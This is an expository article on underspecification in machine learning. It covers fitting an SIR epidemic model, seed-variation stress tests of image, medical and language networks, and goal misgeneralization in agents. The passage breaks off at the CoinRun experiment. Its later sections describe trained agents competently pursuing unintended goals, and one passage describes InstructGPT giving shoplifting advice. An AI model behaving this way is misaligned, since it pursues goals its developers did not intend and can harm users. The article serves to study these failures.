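# Underspecified training and the goals of neural networks outside their training data

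## What does it mean to say that training leaves a goal open?

A training procedure is underspecified when it could return many different models that score equally well on held-out data from the training domain but behave differently on other data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave the usual definition in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* and argued that the condition is common in modern systems. Statisticians had noticed earlier that many models can fit data about equally well. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), a study of financial forecasting models, traces this observation to statistical and econometric writing of the late 1980s.

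Some trained systems are agents, meaning that they act in ways that make sense as the pursuit of a goal. Training can underspecify that goal too, because everything that happened in training may fit several goals, and those goals may call for different actions when circumstances change.

### Training, testing and distribution shift

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A neural network is a model with very many parameters, often billions. Training starts from some initial values and changes them little by little until the model performs well. In supervised learning, the developers supply examples, each pairing an input with its correct label, such as a photograph of a cow with the word "cow". The usual method, gradient descent, repeatedly works out which small change to each parameter would reduce the error and makes that change.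 Reinforcement learning has no labelled answers. An agent acts in an environment, a reward signal scores the results, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), a paper on agents that competently pursue the wrong goal, treats both as one procedure, in which training picks a function from a family of functions because it scores well on the training data, whether it turns images into labels or situations into actions.

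A model could score well on its training examples by memorizing them, so developers keep a random portion of the data out of training and test the finished model on it. The score on this held-out data estimates the model's risk, which is its average error over the training distribution. That distribution consists of the situations the training data are drawn from and how often each occurs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this test as relying on a contract that training and test cases come from the same distribution.

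Distribution shift is any change between the situations seen in training and those met later. Suppose a model diagnoses skin disease from photographs. If a new clinic sends pictures from a different camera, the inputs change but the right diagnosis for each picture stays the same (covariate shift). If the disease becomes more common but looks the same, the frequency of the labels changes (label shift). If dermatologists change the definition of the disease, the right diagnosis for the same picture can change (concept shift). Cases where training leaves a goal open mostly resemble covariate shift, because the situations are new but the right answer in each is unchanged. Developers of large models try to cover more situations by training on very broad data, which often helps. But *From Approximation to Emergence* argues that broad training makes the problem more acute rather than removing it,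 since the situations a model meets in use never exactly match the training mixture.

### The near-optimal set

Let F be the class of functions that a given network could implement, one for each setting of its parameters. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, define for any small number ε the set

F_ε = { f in F : the risk of f on the training distribution is at most ε }.

This is the near-optimal set. (If the labels contain unavoidable errors, so that no model can reach zero risk, ε has to measure the distance from the lowest attainable risk.) Every member passes the held-out test, so the test gives no basis for choosing between them, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the training data alone give insufficient reason to prefer any one member. The definition limits disagreement only on the training distribution. If the risk is the error rate and ε is 1 per cent, two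 members can give different answers on at most 2 per cent of cases from that distribution, but they may differ on every case outside it. The training data may even contain a few of the cases on which two members differ, but too few to change either score much.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar failure, in which the data push training away from the model that the developers want. They cite a classifier of skin lesions that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn round the lesions they judged cancerous. The ink carried information from the doctor's examination that the rest of the image may have lacked, so a model that ignored it would have scored worse. Under underspecification, the wanted model scores about as well as some unwanted ones, and the training procedure may or may not return it. Two models trained in the same way should show the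 same defect if the data are at fault, but may well fail in different ways if the procedure is underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues found such variation in networks for images, text and medical records.

### A worked example: forecasting an epidemic

The clearest of their examples has two parameters and no neural network. Epidemiologists often use a model that sorts a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. Write S and I for the susceptible and infected shares, β for the rate at which an infected person transmits the disease, and D for the average number of days a person stays infectious. Then

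dS/dt = −βSI and dI/dt = βSI − I/D.

D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic with these equations, then fitted the same equations to its early infection counts. The model therefore had exactly the right form, and they only had to estimate β and D.

It could not. At the start of an epidemic nearly everyone is susceptible, so S is close to 1 and the second equation becomes dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)I. Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and the early counts reveal that difference and nothing else about the two parameters. With numbers chosen for illustration:

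| | Long infection | Short infection |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate β (per day) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Infectious period D (days) | 10 | 2 |
| Early growth rate β − 1/D (per day) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Reproduction number R = βD | 3 | 1.4 |
| Peak share infected at one time | 30% | 4.5% |

If both epidemics start with one infected person in a million, each has about 400 infected people per million after thirty days. A health ministry would see the same curve in its counts. But at its peak, the long-infection epidemic has about 300,000 people per million infected at once, compared with about 45,000 for the short-infection epidemic.

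This paragraph explains the last two rows of the table. *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* (Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne, 2023) defines the reproduction number R as the average number of new cases that one person causes in an entirely susceptible population. Someone who infects β people a day for D days causes βD new cases. In the lecture notes *Lockdowns in SIR Models*, the economist Moll (2020) shows that the peak depends only on R. Dividing the second equation by the first gives dI/dS = −1 + 1/(RS). Integrating from the start, where S is near 1 and I near 0, gives I = 1 − S + (ln S)/R. Infections stop rising when each infected person causes just one new case, which happens at S = 1/R, so the peak is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R. *A retrospective assessment of forecasting the peak of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.1* (Keeling and Dyson, 2024) instead expresses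 the peak in terms of the growth rate r and the infectious period D, which amounts to writing R as 1 + rD. Early counts give r, but the peak also depends on D.

A fitting program still returns only one pair. Suppose it uses gradient descent on the squared error, as D'Amour and colleagues did. Early in the epidemic, that error depends on β and D only through the growth rate, β − 1/D. The growth rate is 1/D² times as sensitive to D as to β, so each step changes D by 1/D² times as much as it changes β. That ratio is a hundredth near D = 10 and a quarter near D = 2. Consider two fits that both start at β = 0.5. If D starts at 10, the growth rate is 0.4, which is too fast, so the descent lowers β to 0.3, barely changes D, and ends at the long-infection epidemic. If D starts at 2, the growth rate is zero, which is too slow, so the descent raises β to about 0.69 and D to about 2.05, very nearly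 the short-infection epidemic. Both fits reproduce the early counts, but their forecasts differ because D started at different values.

The forecast also depends on how the programmer writes the equations. Suppose the program adjusts the recovery rate 1/D instead of D, starting from the same β of 0.5 and D of ten days. Gradient descent then changes β and 1/D by equal amounts, and ends at a β of 0.4 and an infectious period of five days. R is then 2, and the forecast peak is about 15 per cent. In their own simulation, D'Amour and colleagues varied the starting value of D and got widely varying forecasts. Two parameter pairs that fitted the early data identically gave peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

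A starting value and a choice of parameter are both examples of inductive bias, which is anything other than the data that makes a learning procedure prefer one fitting model to another. Gordon and desJardins, in a survey, quote Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition, "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the training instances. Every learning procedure needs an inductive bias, because the training instances alone imply nothing about other cases. In a neural network, it includes the architecture (how the network's parts connect), the optimizer (the rule for changing the parameters), the starting weights, and any earlier training on other data. For this reason, *Same Error, Different Function* attributes underspecification to the whole pipeline, from data preparation to the validation test, and not to the model class alone.

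More data of the same kind would not have fixed the forecast. Case and colleagues simulated outbreaks and measured how much an analyst could expect to learn about each quantity. When all the observations came before the peak, increasing their number from 10 to 40 did little to narrow the estimates of β or R. Observations from later in the outbreak helped much more, because by then the epidemic had passed through conditions in which different parameter pairs give different counts.

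Forecasters of the Omicron wave in England in December 2021 faced this difficulty in practice. According to Keeling and Dyson, the early data showed clearly that the new variant was outgrowing the old one, but did not reliably determine how severe it was or how quickly one infection led to the next. Their group at Warwick projected peak daily hospital admissions from 1,500 to 25,000, depending on the assumed severity and restrictions. The example is imperfect because Keeling and Dyson trace much of the difficulty to a wrong assumption about how cautiously people would behave in the future, which a fit to past counts cannot show. When epidemiologists narrow the range, they use outside evidence. D'Amour and colleagues mention studies of the virus in patients, which help estimate D, and surveys of how often people meet, which help estimate β.

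### From predictions to goals

Suppose developers train a robot to water plants in a greenhouse, rewarding it for each wilting plant it waters and penalizing it for each healthy plant it drenches. A heater at the north end dries out the plants beside it, so the wilting plants in training are always the ones nearest the heater. A network that steers the robot towards wilting plants earns the full reward, and so does one that steers it towards the plants nearest the heater. The developers then move the robot to a building where a draught from the south door dries out the plants instead. The first network still steers the robot to the wilting plants. Although the reward was correct throughout, the second steers it past them, avoiding every obstacle on the way, and drenches the healthy plants beside the heater.

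The definition of the near-optimal set also works for agents if we replace error with lost reward. The set then contains every policy (a rule from situations to actions) whose average reward in training is within ε of the best possible. Both greenhouse networks are in it, and so are stranger ones, such as a network that seeks out wilting plants except in buildings with a south door. A complication specific to agents is that the robot's movements help determine which situations it meets, so its training distribution depends partly on its behavior.

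The robot's goal here is a description of its behaviour. Shah and colleagues call behaviour consistent with a goal when an observer can view it as performing the corresponding task well. They do not require the robot to represent the goal internally or to desire it. On this definition, one robot can have several goals at the same time. In the training greenhouse, its behaviour is consistent with both watering wilting plants and watering whatever stands near the heater, and these goals call for different actions only in the new building.

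Training leaves a goal open when the training data fit more than one extension of it, meaning more than one way of applying the goal to situations that training did not cover. The finished network still produces some output for every input, so a robot will do something definite in a building it was not trained in, and a developer could find out what by running it there. But the developer could not have learned this in advance from the training record.

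If the training data do not determine how a goal extends beyond them, the inductive bias does, as the starting value of D determined the epidemic forecast. It is less clear whether that makes the result arbitrary. D'Amour and colleagues write that a pipeline sensitive only to performance on the training distribution returns "an arbitrarily chosen predictor" from the near-optimal set. In the epidemic example, "arbitrary" could describe three different situations. A program might draw the starting value of D at random, so that each run gives a new forecast. It might always start from ten days because a programmer once typed that number, which makes the forecast repeatable but not justified. Or it might start from ten days because doctors had observed that patients stay infectious for about that long. The infection counts do not determine the forecast in any of these situations, but in the third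 the programmer has a good reason for it. The main dispute is whether the inductive biases of neural networks ever provide such a reason for how a goal extends.

Philosophers face the same question about people. Someone may spend years trying to save souls and then come to believe that souls do not exist. The past cases in which the old goal gave clear guidance are consistent with several new goals, such as relieving suffering or reforming conduct, and they do not determine which of these, if any, the person should now adopt.

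## Do networks that fit the same data equally well behave differently elsewhere?

For a two-parameter epidemic model, algebra shows which parameter pairs fit the early counts equally well. Nobody can list all the near-optimal parameter settings of a network with millions of parameters, so D'Amour and colleagues sampled some. They ran one training pipeline several times, changing only a small detail between runs, usually the random seed, and checked that the resulting networks scored almost equally on held-out data. Then they put every network through the same stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe behaviour that the held-out test does not cover. Some stress tests compare accuracy across subgroups, such as patients with different skin types. Others take inputs from a new source, such as an unfamiliar camera, or change one detail of an input and check whether the output changes when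 it should not.

If the copies get different scores on the stress test, there are two possible explanations other than underspecification. The copies may not have been equally good to begin with, so D'Amour and colleagues checked whether held-out scores predicted stress-test scores. The differences may also be noise, because any test set is finite and some copies will score higher on it by chance.

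Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained the same network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The best copy beat the worst by 1.4 percentage points on the test images. He then split the test images into two halves. Copies in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so almost all of their advantage on the first half was chance. The copies did make different mistakes, though. About 64 per cent misclassified one photograph and 39 per cent another, and a copy's answer on the first had no bearing on its answer on the second. Jordan adds that the real differences between copies are large when the test images come from a different distribution than the training images.

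The protocol also helps distinguish underspecification from what D'Amour and colleagues call structural failures, which every copy should share, like the one with the surgical ink. Most stress tests produce both, because all the copies get worse, but some more than others.

### Photographs

The largest experiment used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories. D'Amour and colleagues trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard network for recognizing images, changing only the seed. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million other images, and fine-tuned it thirty times, which means they continued training it on a smaller, more specific dataset. One stress test, ImageNet-C, applies artificial corruptions such as blur to ImageNet's test pictures. The other, ObjectNet, shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives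 the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

| Test | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

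The spread in accuracy among the ResNet-50 copies was more than twenty times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Both tests use the same pictures apart from the corruption, so a smaller sample cannot explain the difference. Held-out scores did not predict which copies did better on corrupted images. The confidence intervals for their correlation with each ImageNet-C score all included zero, although a comparison of fifty copies with nearly equal held-out accuracy could miss a modest correlation.

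Still, the spread of a few points is small compared with the drop in accuracy that all fifty copies shared, from 76 per cent to about 20. A developer who expected the network to cope with pixelated images would have been wrong whichever seed she used.

The ObjectNet result needs similar care. Two ResNet-50 copies gave different answers on 51 per cent of ObjectNet images and 16 per cent of ImageNet images. The ImageNet figure rises to 24.5 per cent in a fairer comparison that uses only categories also found in ObjectNet. Even then, networks that are wrong more often have more room to be wrong in different ways. The copies erred on 74 per cent of ObjectNet images and 24 per cent of ImageNet images, so disagreement grew roughly in proportion to error. D'Amour and colleagues provide better evidence by testing how likely a spread in accuracy as wide as the observed one would be if errors fell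 on the copies at random. For ObjectNet, the probability was about 0.2 per cent for ResNet-50 and lower still for BiT, compared with 20 and 47 per cent respectively for ordinary ImageNet. Some copies therefore really were better on ObjectNet, but for ResNet-50 the standard deviation of accuracy was only a fifth of a percentage point.

With BiT, greater scale and broader data did not reliably narrow the differences between copies. BiT's copies were far more accurate than ResNet-50's on every stress test, but their accuracy varied less only on pixelated images, and it varied more on images with altered contrast and on ObjectNet. All thirty copies started from the same pretrained network, so the experiment could not detect variation that arises in pretraining.

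### Medical images and records

D'Amour and colleagues then fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained the copies on photographs from four types of camera and stress-tested them on a fifth. The copies' ability to rank diseased eyes above healthy ones varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set. Some extra variation was to be expected, because only 287 images came from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but a statistical test that allowed for the sample sizes gave a p-value of 0.007 for the difference. On the four familiar cameras, two of the copies reported probabilities of disease that matched the true frequencies about equally well, but on the fifth they diverged markedly. A clinic that refers every patient above a fixed probability could therefore refer different people depending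 on which copy it had installed.

The evidence on skin disease is weaker, and D'Amour and colleagues call it exploratory. They compared ten copies of a skin classifier across skin types. The copies differed more in accuracy on some skin types than they did overall, but sampling noise could explain this for three of the four types tested. For the fourth, sampling noise alone would produce so wide a spread 3 per cent of the time. In four tests, at least one result that extreme would occur by chance about one time in nine.

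D'Amour and colleagues tested fifteen versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records, combining three network designs with five seeds each. The versions scored similarly on held-out data. Hospital records contain signs of illness but also traces of hospital routine, such as the hour at which a nurse draws blood. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and deleted blood tests irrelevant to the diagnosis, scores fell and varied more between versions. Two versions that differed only in their seed mostly changed their decisions for different patients or at different times.

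They also trained a version without the time of day, and it matched the original's held-out score. They describe this result as preliminary, but it is a direct check for structural failure. If the data had rewarded reliance on the time of day, removing it should have lowered the score. It did not, so the data allowed that reliance but did not require it.

### Language and gender

The language experiments used BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained it five times and fine-tuned each result twenty times, which gave a hundred models for each task. In one task, the model rates how similar two sentences are. The stress test compares its rating for a pair such as "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" with its rating for the same pair when "a man" replaces "a woman". A model that ignores gender should rate both pairs the same. D'Amour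 and colleagues measured reliance on gender by correlating, across professions, the difference between the two ratings with the share of workers who are women.

That correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the hundred models. In a second task, identifying whom a pronoun refers to, it ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 between different types of model, so changing the seed mattered about as much as changing the type. Models that did better on either task relied on gender only slightly more, with rank correlations of 0.21 and 0.08. A model could therefore do either task well without relying heavily on gender.

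Models that shared a pretraining run tended to resemble one another, especially on the pronoun task. The effect of the pretraining seed persisted across twenty different fine-tuning runs.

In a third task the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Held-out accuracy stayed between 83.4 and 84.4 per cent across copies, while scores on most stress tests varied far more. Scores on different stress tests were only loosely related, so a copy that ignored one misleading cue could still rely on another. Held-out accuracy correlated somewhat with accuracy on sentences with spelling errors (a rank correlation of about 0.4), but hardly at all with accuracy on sentence pairs that share many words and differ in meaning.

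### Genetic scores and a mathematical case

Underspecification can also occur in models simpler than deep networks, such as polygenic risk scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. Many variants nearly always occur together, so it is hard to tell from the data which one affects the trait. Analysts usually sort variants into clusters and keep one representative of each. D'Amour and colleagues used the records of mostly British participants in the UK Biobank to build a thousand scores for pressure inside the eye, choosing different representatives each time.

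The thousand scores did about equally well on other British participants. On non-British participants their accuracy varied much more, and the rank correlation between accuracy in the two groups was only 0.135. The scores built with the standard rule for choosing representatives were slightly better than the rest in the British group and no better in the non-British group. A likely explanation is that a variant that accompanies the causal one in one population may not in another.

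D'Amour and colleagues also proved that the same thing happens in a simplified network. Its output is

f(x) = θᵀσ(Wx),

where x is the input, W is a large table of random weights that training never changes, σ replaces negative numbers with zero, and θ is a list of weights that training does adjust. If θ has more entries than there are training examples, many choices of θ fit the examples perfectly. Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the one with the smallest entries, in the sense of the smallest sum of squares. The data and the choice of θ are then settled, and only the random table W differs between two runs.

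As the network, the data and the number of input features grow in proportion, two networks with independently drawn random tables W₀ and W reach indistinguishable error on the training distribution, but they can behave very differently outside it. Adding a small constant vector to every input, chosen for the network with table W₀, can raise that network's error about threefold while hardly affecting the network with table W. The direction of shift that most harms each network depends on its random table.

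This result is limited as evidence about practice because someone has to choose the harmful shift with a particular network in mind, whereas ordinary shifts, such as a change of camera or hospital, are not chosen to suit a network's random weights. The proof shows that networks with equal held-out error can behave very differently under a small shift. How often ordinary shifts have this effect is an empirical question.

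### What changing the seed can miss

D'Amour and colleagues say that their method underestimates underspecification, because the seed is only one of many arbitrary choices in a pipeline, along with the optimizer, the size of the training steps and the way the data are represented. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, give a case in which changing the seed reveals no underspecification.

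In one experiment, each image was a collage of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. In training, all four pictures matched the label, so a network could get every answer right by reading any one of them. In each of four test sets, only one picture, a different one each time, still matched the label. Networks trained in the ordinary way scored above 99 per cent when that picture was the handwritten digit. On the other three test sets, even the best of eight networks did no better than guessing.

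Under the protocol, eight copies that fail alike look like a structural failure. But the training data gave no more reason to use the digit than the other pictures, and the networks used it because it was the easiest to read. So variation between seeds is good evidence of underspecification, but its absence is poor evidence that the data determined what the networks learned. Checking this requires looking for another model that does equally well in training, as the kidney experiment did by removing the clock.

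Teney and colleagues search for such models directly. They train several networks together and add a penalty that pushes them to use different features. For any input x, the gradient ∇f(x) shows which small changes to x would most affect the network's output. The penalty for networks f₁ and f₂ is

cos²(∇f₁(x), ∇f₂(x)),

which is zero when the two gradients are at right angles. On its own, this penalty led networks to rely on single pixels, which are different features but useless ones. A second penalty therefore keeps each gradient close to the directions in which realistic images vary. With both penalties and some further fine-tuning, the best of eight networks on each test set scored 99.7 per cent for the digit, 90.9 for the house number, 81.4 for the clothing and 67.4 for the vehicle. Networks trained directly on data like each test set scored 99.9, 92.4, 80.8 and 68.6.

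The number of accurate but different networks that can be trained this way serves as a measure of underspecification, in place of a formal definition that is hard to compute. Teney and colleagues define the degree of underspecification as the fraction of all possible models, by volume, taken up by the largest set whose members have low training and validation error and nearly always give different answers from one another on shifted data. Read literally, this definition is too strict for the yes-or-no tasks to which they apply it, because three models cannot all give different answers to a question with only two possible answers. In practice, they count networks that use different features, whatever answers those networks give.

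Teney and colleagues suggest counting how many networks reach low error, but this count also depends on how finely the networks divide the evidence. The collages contain four pictures, yet the method worked well with as many as 24 networks, because the larger groups learned smaller pieces of each picture. It broke down beyond 24, which was close to their estimate of the number of independent ways in which the images vary. A high count therefore shows that the solution is far from unique, but not how many readings a person would recognize as distinct. They leave a thorough validation of this measure to future work.

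### Shifts that leave little room for differences

Much evidence, however, suggests that networks with equal held-out accuracy often have similar accuracy on shifted data too. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained and tested more than 3,000 models that varied in architecture, training time, amount of data and seed. They plotted each model's accuracy on the training distribution against its accuracy on a shifted one. After a standard rescaling of the axes, the points often fell almost exactly on a line. The R², which is 1 for a perfect line, was 0.995 across 1,060 models for a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set, 0.996 for a new ImageNet test set and 0.984 for satellite photographs from later years.

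For some shifts, Miller and colleagues found no clear linear relationship between a model's accuracy on data like its training data and its accuracy on the shifted data. One such shift was the addition of random noise to images. Another was in Camelyon17, a collection of breast tissue images that tests whether a model can recognize tumours at a hospital that supplied no training data. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Models with 95 per cent accuracy on the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 per cent, the level of guessing, to 95 per cent at the new one. The variation remained after Miller and colleagues averaged each design over ten runs, so the model's design mattered as well as the seed. Teney and colleagues found even more variation on the same data by retraining only the last step of an already trained network. Changing the seed gave nearly identical results,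 but adding penalties that pushed the versions to differ spread the accuracies widely in both directions. Accuracy on the training hospitals did not predict which versions would do well elsewhere.

These findings are compatible with those of D'Amour and colleagues. Miller and colleagues compared models that ranged from poor to excellent, and a strong trend across that range can coexist with some scatter at each level of accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues compared models at a single level, where only the scatter is visible. The two sets of results also agree on altered brightness, which produced one of the clean lines on CIFAR-10 and separated the fifty ResNet-50 copies less than any other corruption tested. A line relates only overall accuracy, so two models at the same point on it can still make mistakes on different images.

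The disagreement is about what developers should infer. Miller and colleagues write that improving accuracy on the training distribution "reliably improves out-of-distribution performance". Teney and colleagues reply that, without further assumptions, held-out accuracy is not a reliable way to pick the model that will do best under a shift. Both can point to real datasets, but they differ on whether the shifts met in use are more like moving to a newly collected test set or to a new hospital.

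Developers may be able to tell, without labelling new data, whether held-out accuracy predicts accuracy after a shift. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) measured how often pairs of networks gave the same answer before and after a shift. When accuracy after the shift had a strong linear relationship with accuracy before it, agreement did too, with almost the same slope. When the relationship was weak for accuracy, it was also weak for agreement. Measuring agreement requires only the networks' answers, so a hospital could run several models on its own unlabelled images to learn something about whether held-out accuracy is a reliable guide there.

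### Language models and scale

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. Average accuracy on standard multiple-choice tests was mostly consistent across seeds, except in two of the fifty runs, both at the largest size, in which the training error had suddenly spiked. Answers to individual questions were much less consistent. Models that differed only in seed had an agreement score of about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

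Scores on tests of gender bias varied a good deal between seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the tests are too small and too poorly made to measure real differences. Unreliable testing could also explain why D'Amour and colleagues found that five copies of BERT differed more from each other on a stereotype test than the top six models on its public leaderboard did. It is less likely to explain why models clustered by pretraining run on the pronoun task.

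Seeds matter in fine-tuning as well. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found that accuracy across five fine-tuning seeds had a variance of up to 18 on some language tasks, a standard deviation of about four percentage points, and that no seed was consistently best. These differences appeared on ordinary tests, so the models were not equally good and the result is not clear evidence of underspecification. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) comes closer, finding that three fine-tuning seeds produced moderate variation in how strongly models showed human-like errors of reasoning, and slightly less in general knowledge.

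*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) gives the clearest recent case of networks that perform equally well in training but differently later. Yang and Park trained 278 small language models, differing only in seed, on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The cities appeared only as codes, so a model had to work out their layout from the statements. Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model on a new task, computing the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test examples mixed the two groups.

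After pretraining, the errors of the 278 models were within 5 per cent of each other. After fine-tuning, most were accurate on new questions like those they were fine-tuned on. On the mixed questions, accuracy ranged from 7 to 50 per cent, and 216 models scored no higher than the range that Yang and Park treat as failure. Pretraining error was a poor predictor of which models did well. The 27 models with the lowest error included only two of the fifteen that did best on mixed questions, about as many as 27 chosen at random would. When Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the models fourteen times each, the fine-tuning seed usually mattered much less than the pretraining seed.

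They traced the difference to the models' internal representations, the patterns of numbers a network computes for each city. Training two weak models to reproduce a strong model's internal patterns raised their accuracy on mixed questions to 27 and 28 per cent, while training them to reproduce its outputs left their accuracy at about 7 per cent. Before any of this, the weak and strong models already agreed on the most likely next symbol 81 per cent of the time, so close agreement on the pretraining data was not enough to tell which model would generalize after further training.

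Yang and Park also fine-tuned the ten-seed models of van der Wal and colleagues on facts about invented people and places, then asked questions that required combining two facts. Accuracy across seeds ranged from 21 to 32 per cent for models with 160 million parameters and from 30 to 54 per cent for models with 410 million. The larger models did better and varied more across seeds, but this comparison covers only two sizes, and the two faulty runs among the larger models may have widened their range.

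At three billion parameters, the evidence is thin but more reassuring. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether a model benefits from training on artificial data before it sees ordinary text. All three seeds showed a benefit of roughly the same size overall, but only two showed a benefit in recall of exact wording. These results are average benchmark scores, not stress tests, so they could hide the kind of variation that D'Amour and colleagues found. Most of the other configurations ran only once, because the three-billion-parameter experiments already used about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten repeated runs of a seven-billion-parameter model, but its developers have not released the resulting models, so outsiders cannot stress-test them.

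## Can an agent's goal be left open in the same way?

The networks in these experiments answer questions: they label a photograph, estimate a risk or supply the next word. An agent chooses actions, and if several networks fit its training equally well, they may differ in what their actions achieve. Shah and colleagues give an example small enough to solve by hand. A traveller, Alice, wants software to book her flights and shows it two of her past choices. The software scores each flight as

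c × cost + s × stops + n × night,

where "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 for a day flight. It then looks for weights c, s and n that give Alice's flight the top score both times.

| | Alice took | Alice turned down |
|---|---|---|
| One trip | cost 7, non-stop, night | cost 4, one stop, night; cost 8, one stop, day |
| Another trip | cost 8, non-stop, night | cost 5, one stop, night; cost 7, one stop, day |

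Weights fit Alice's choices as long as s is no greater than any of 3c, n − c and n + c. Her real weights, c = −1, s = −5 and n = −3, fit. She dislikes stops most, then night flights, then expense. But c = 1, s = −5 and n = 2 also fit, and these weights favour expensive flights at night. Both times, Alice took the only non-stop flight on offer, so her choices suggest a strong dislike of stops but don't settle whether the other two weights are positive or negative. Software that ended up with the second set of weights would still avoid stops, but if it were offered several non-stop flights, it would book her an expensive one at night.

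Researchers have to infer a deep network's goal from its behaviour, because the network does not store the goal as three readable numbers. They therefore need some way to tell a wrong goal from an ordinary breakdown.

### Defining goal misgeneralization

Koch, Langosco and colleagues published what they believed were the first explicit demonstrations of an agent competently pursuing the wrong goal in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They called this an objective robustness failure. The revised version, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues), adopted the term "goal misgeneralization", which Shah and colleagues had proposed.

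Their definition has two parts. The agent must earn low reward in the new setting, and it must still act towards some goal there. The second part needs a test, because otherwise an agent that blundered into a wall could count as pursuing walls. Koch and colleagues took their test from earlier work on telling agents from "devices", which are fixed rules that map what is directly ahead to the next move. For a path τ through the environment, they compute two probabilities:

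- p_agt(τ), the probability of the path if something were heading for a goal, averaged over all the goals it might have and allowing for some random moves;
- p_dev(τ), the probability of the path if a device produced it, averaged over all possible devices.

An agent shows goal misgeneralization if, in the new setting, its reward is low and p_agt is greater than p_dev on average over its paths.

They checked the test on artificial paths in a grid of 20 by 20 squares. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better fit.

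| Path | Fit as an agent | Fit as a device | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the target, which is where it was in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the target's old position after the target has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random until it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| Goes to the target wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test distinguishes a path that leads to the wrong place from one that leads nowhere in particular. It is hard to apply to larger problems because someone has to list the possible goals and assign each a probability, and the computation soon becomes intractable. For video games, Koch and colleagues mostly described the goal that best predicted the agent's behavior.

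Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for any learning system, including ones trained without rewards, but they also require that the model be capable of the intended task in the new setting. They provisionally count a model as capable if a little further training or a better prompt would get it to do the task well. Suppose an agent meant to collect coins never learned to jump, and in new levels it runs along the ground beneath coins on ledges. Koch and colleagues' definition could count this as goal misgeneralization, because the agent runs purposefully but earns little reward, while under Shah and colleagues' definition it is a failure of capability.

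Plain loss of competence is easy to produce. The Langosco slides show it by changing the contrast of an agent's input images. Shah and colleagues turned an agent's view upside down, and the agent got stuck near the top of the map. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) explains why losing competence differs in an important way from pursuing the wrong goal, using an agent that plans with two learned parts. One part predicts the outcome of each action, and the other scores the predicted outcomes. Better predictions would make an incompetent agent more competent, but if the scores are wrong, better predictions make the agent more effective at reaching the wrong outcomes.

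Goal misgeneralization also differs from the problem of a badly written reward. If developers reward the wrong thing, an agent can score highly while doing something they did not want. Koch and colleagues point out that goal misgeneralization instead leads to poor scores on the training reward. This suggests checking how the original reward would have scored the unwanted behaviour to tell the two apart. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that one system can have both problems.

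The check is sometimes impossible. InstructGPT, a language model fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when a user asked how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspected goal misgeneralization. If nearly all the training questions were innocent, "give an informative answer" would have fitted the ratings as well as "give an informative answer unless it does harm". But the developers had told raters to put helpfulness first, so the raters might have approved of the shoplifting advice. One of the developers guessed that ratings of such answers were noisy, and Shah and colleagues left the case undecided.

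### CoinRun

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so an agent cannot do well by memorizing a few of them. In the standard game, the coin is always at the far right. Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 such levels, rewarding it only for reaching the coin. They then ran it on new levels where the coin was in a random but reachable place.

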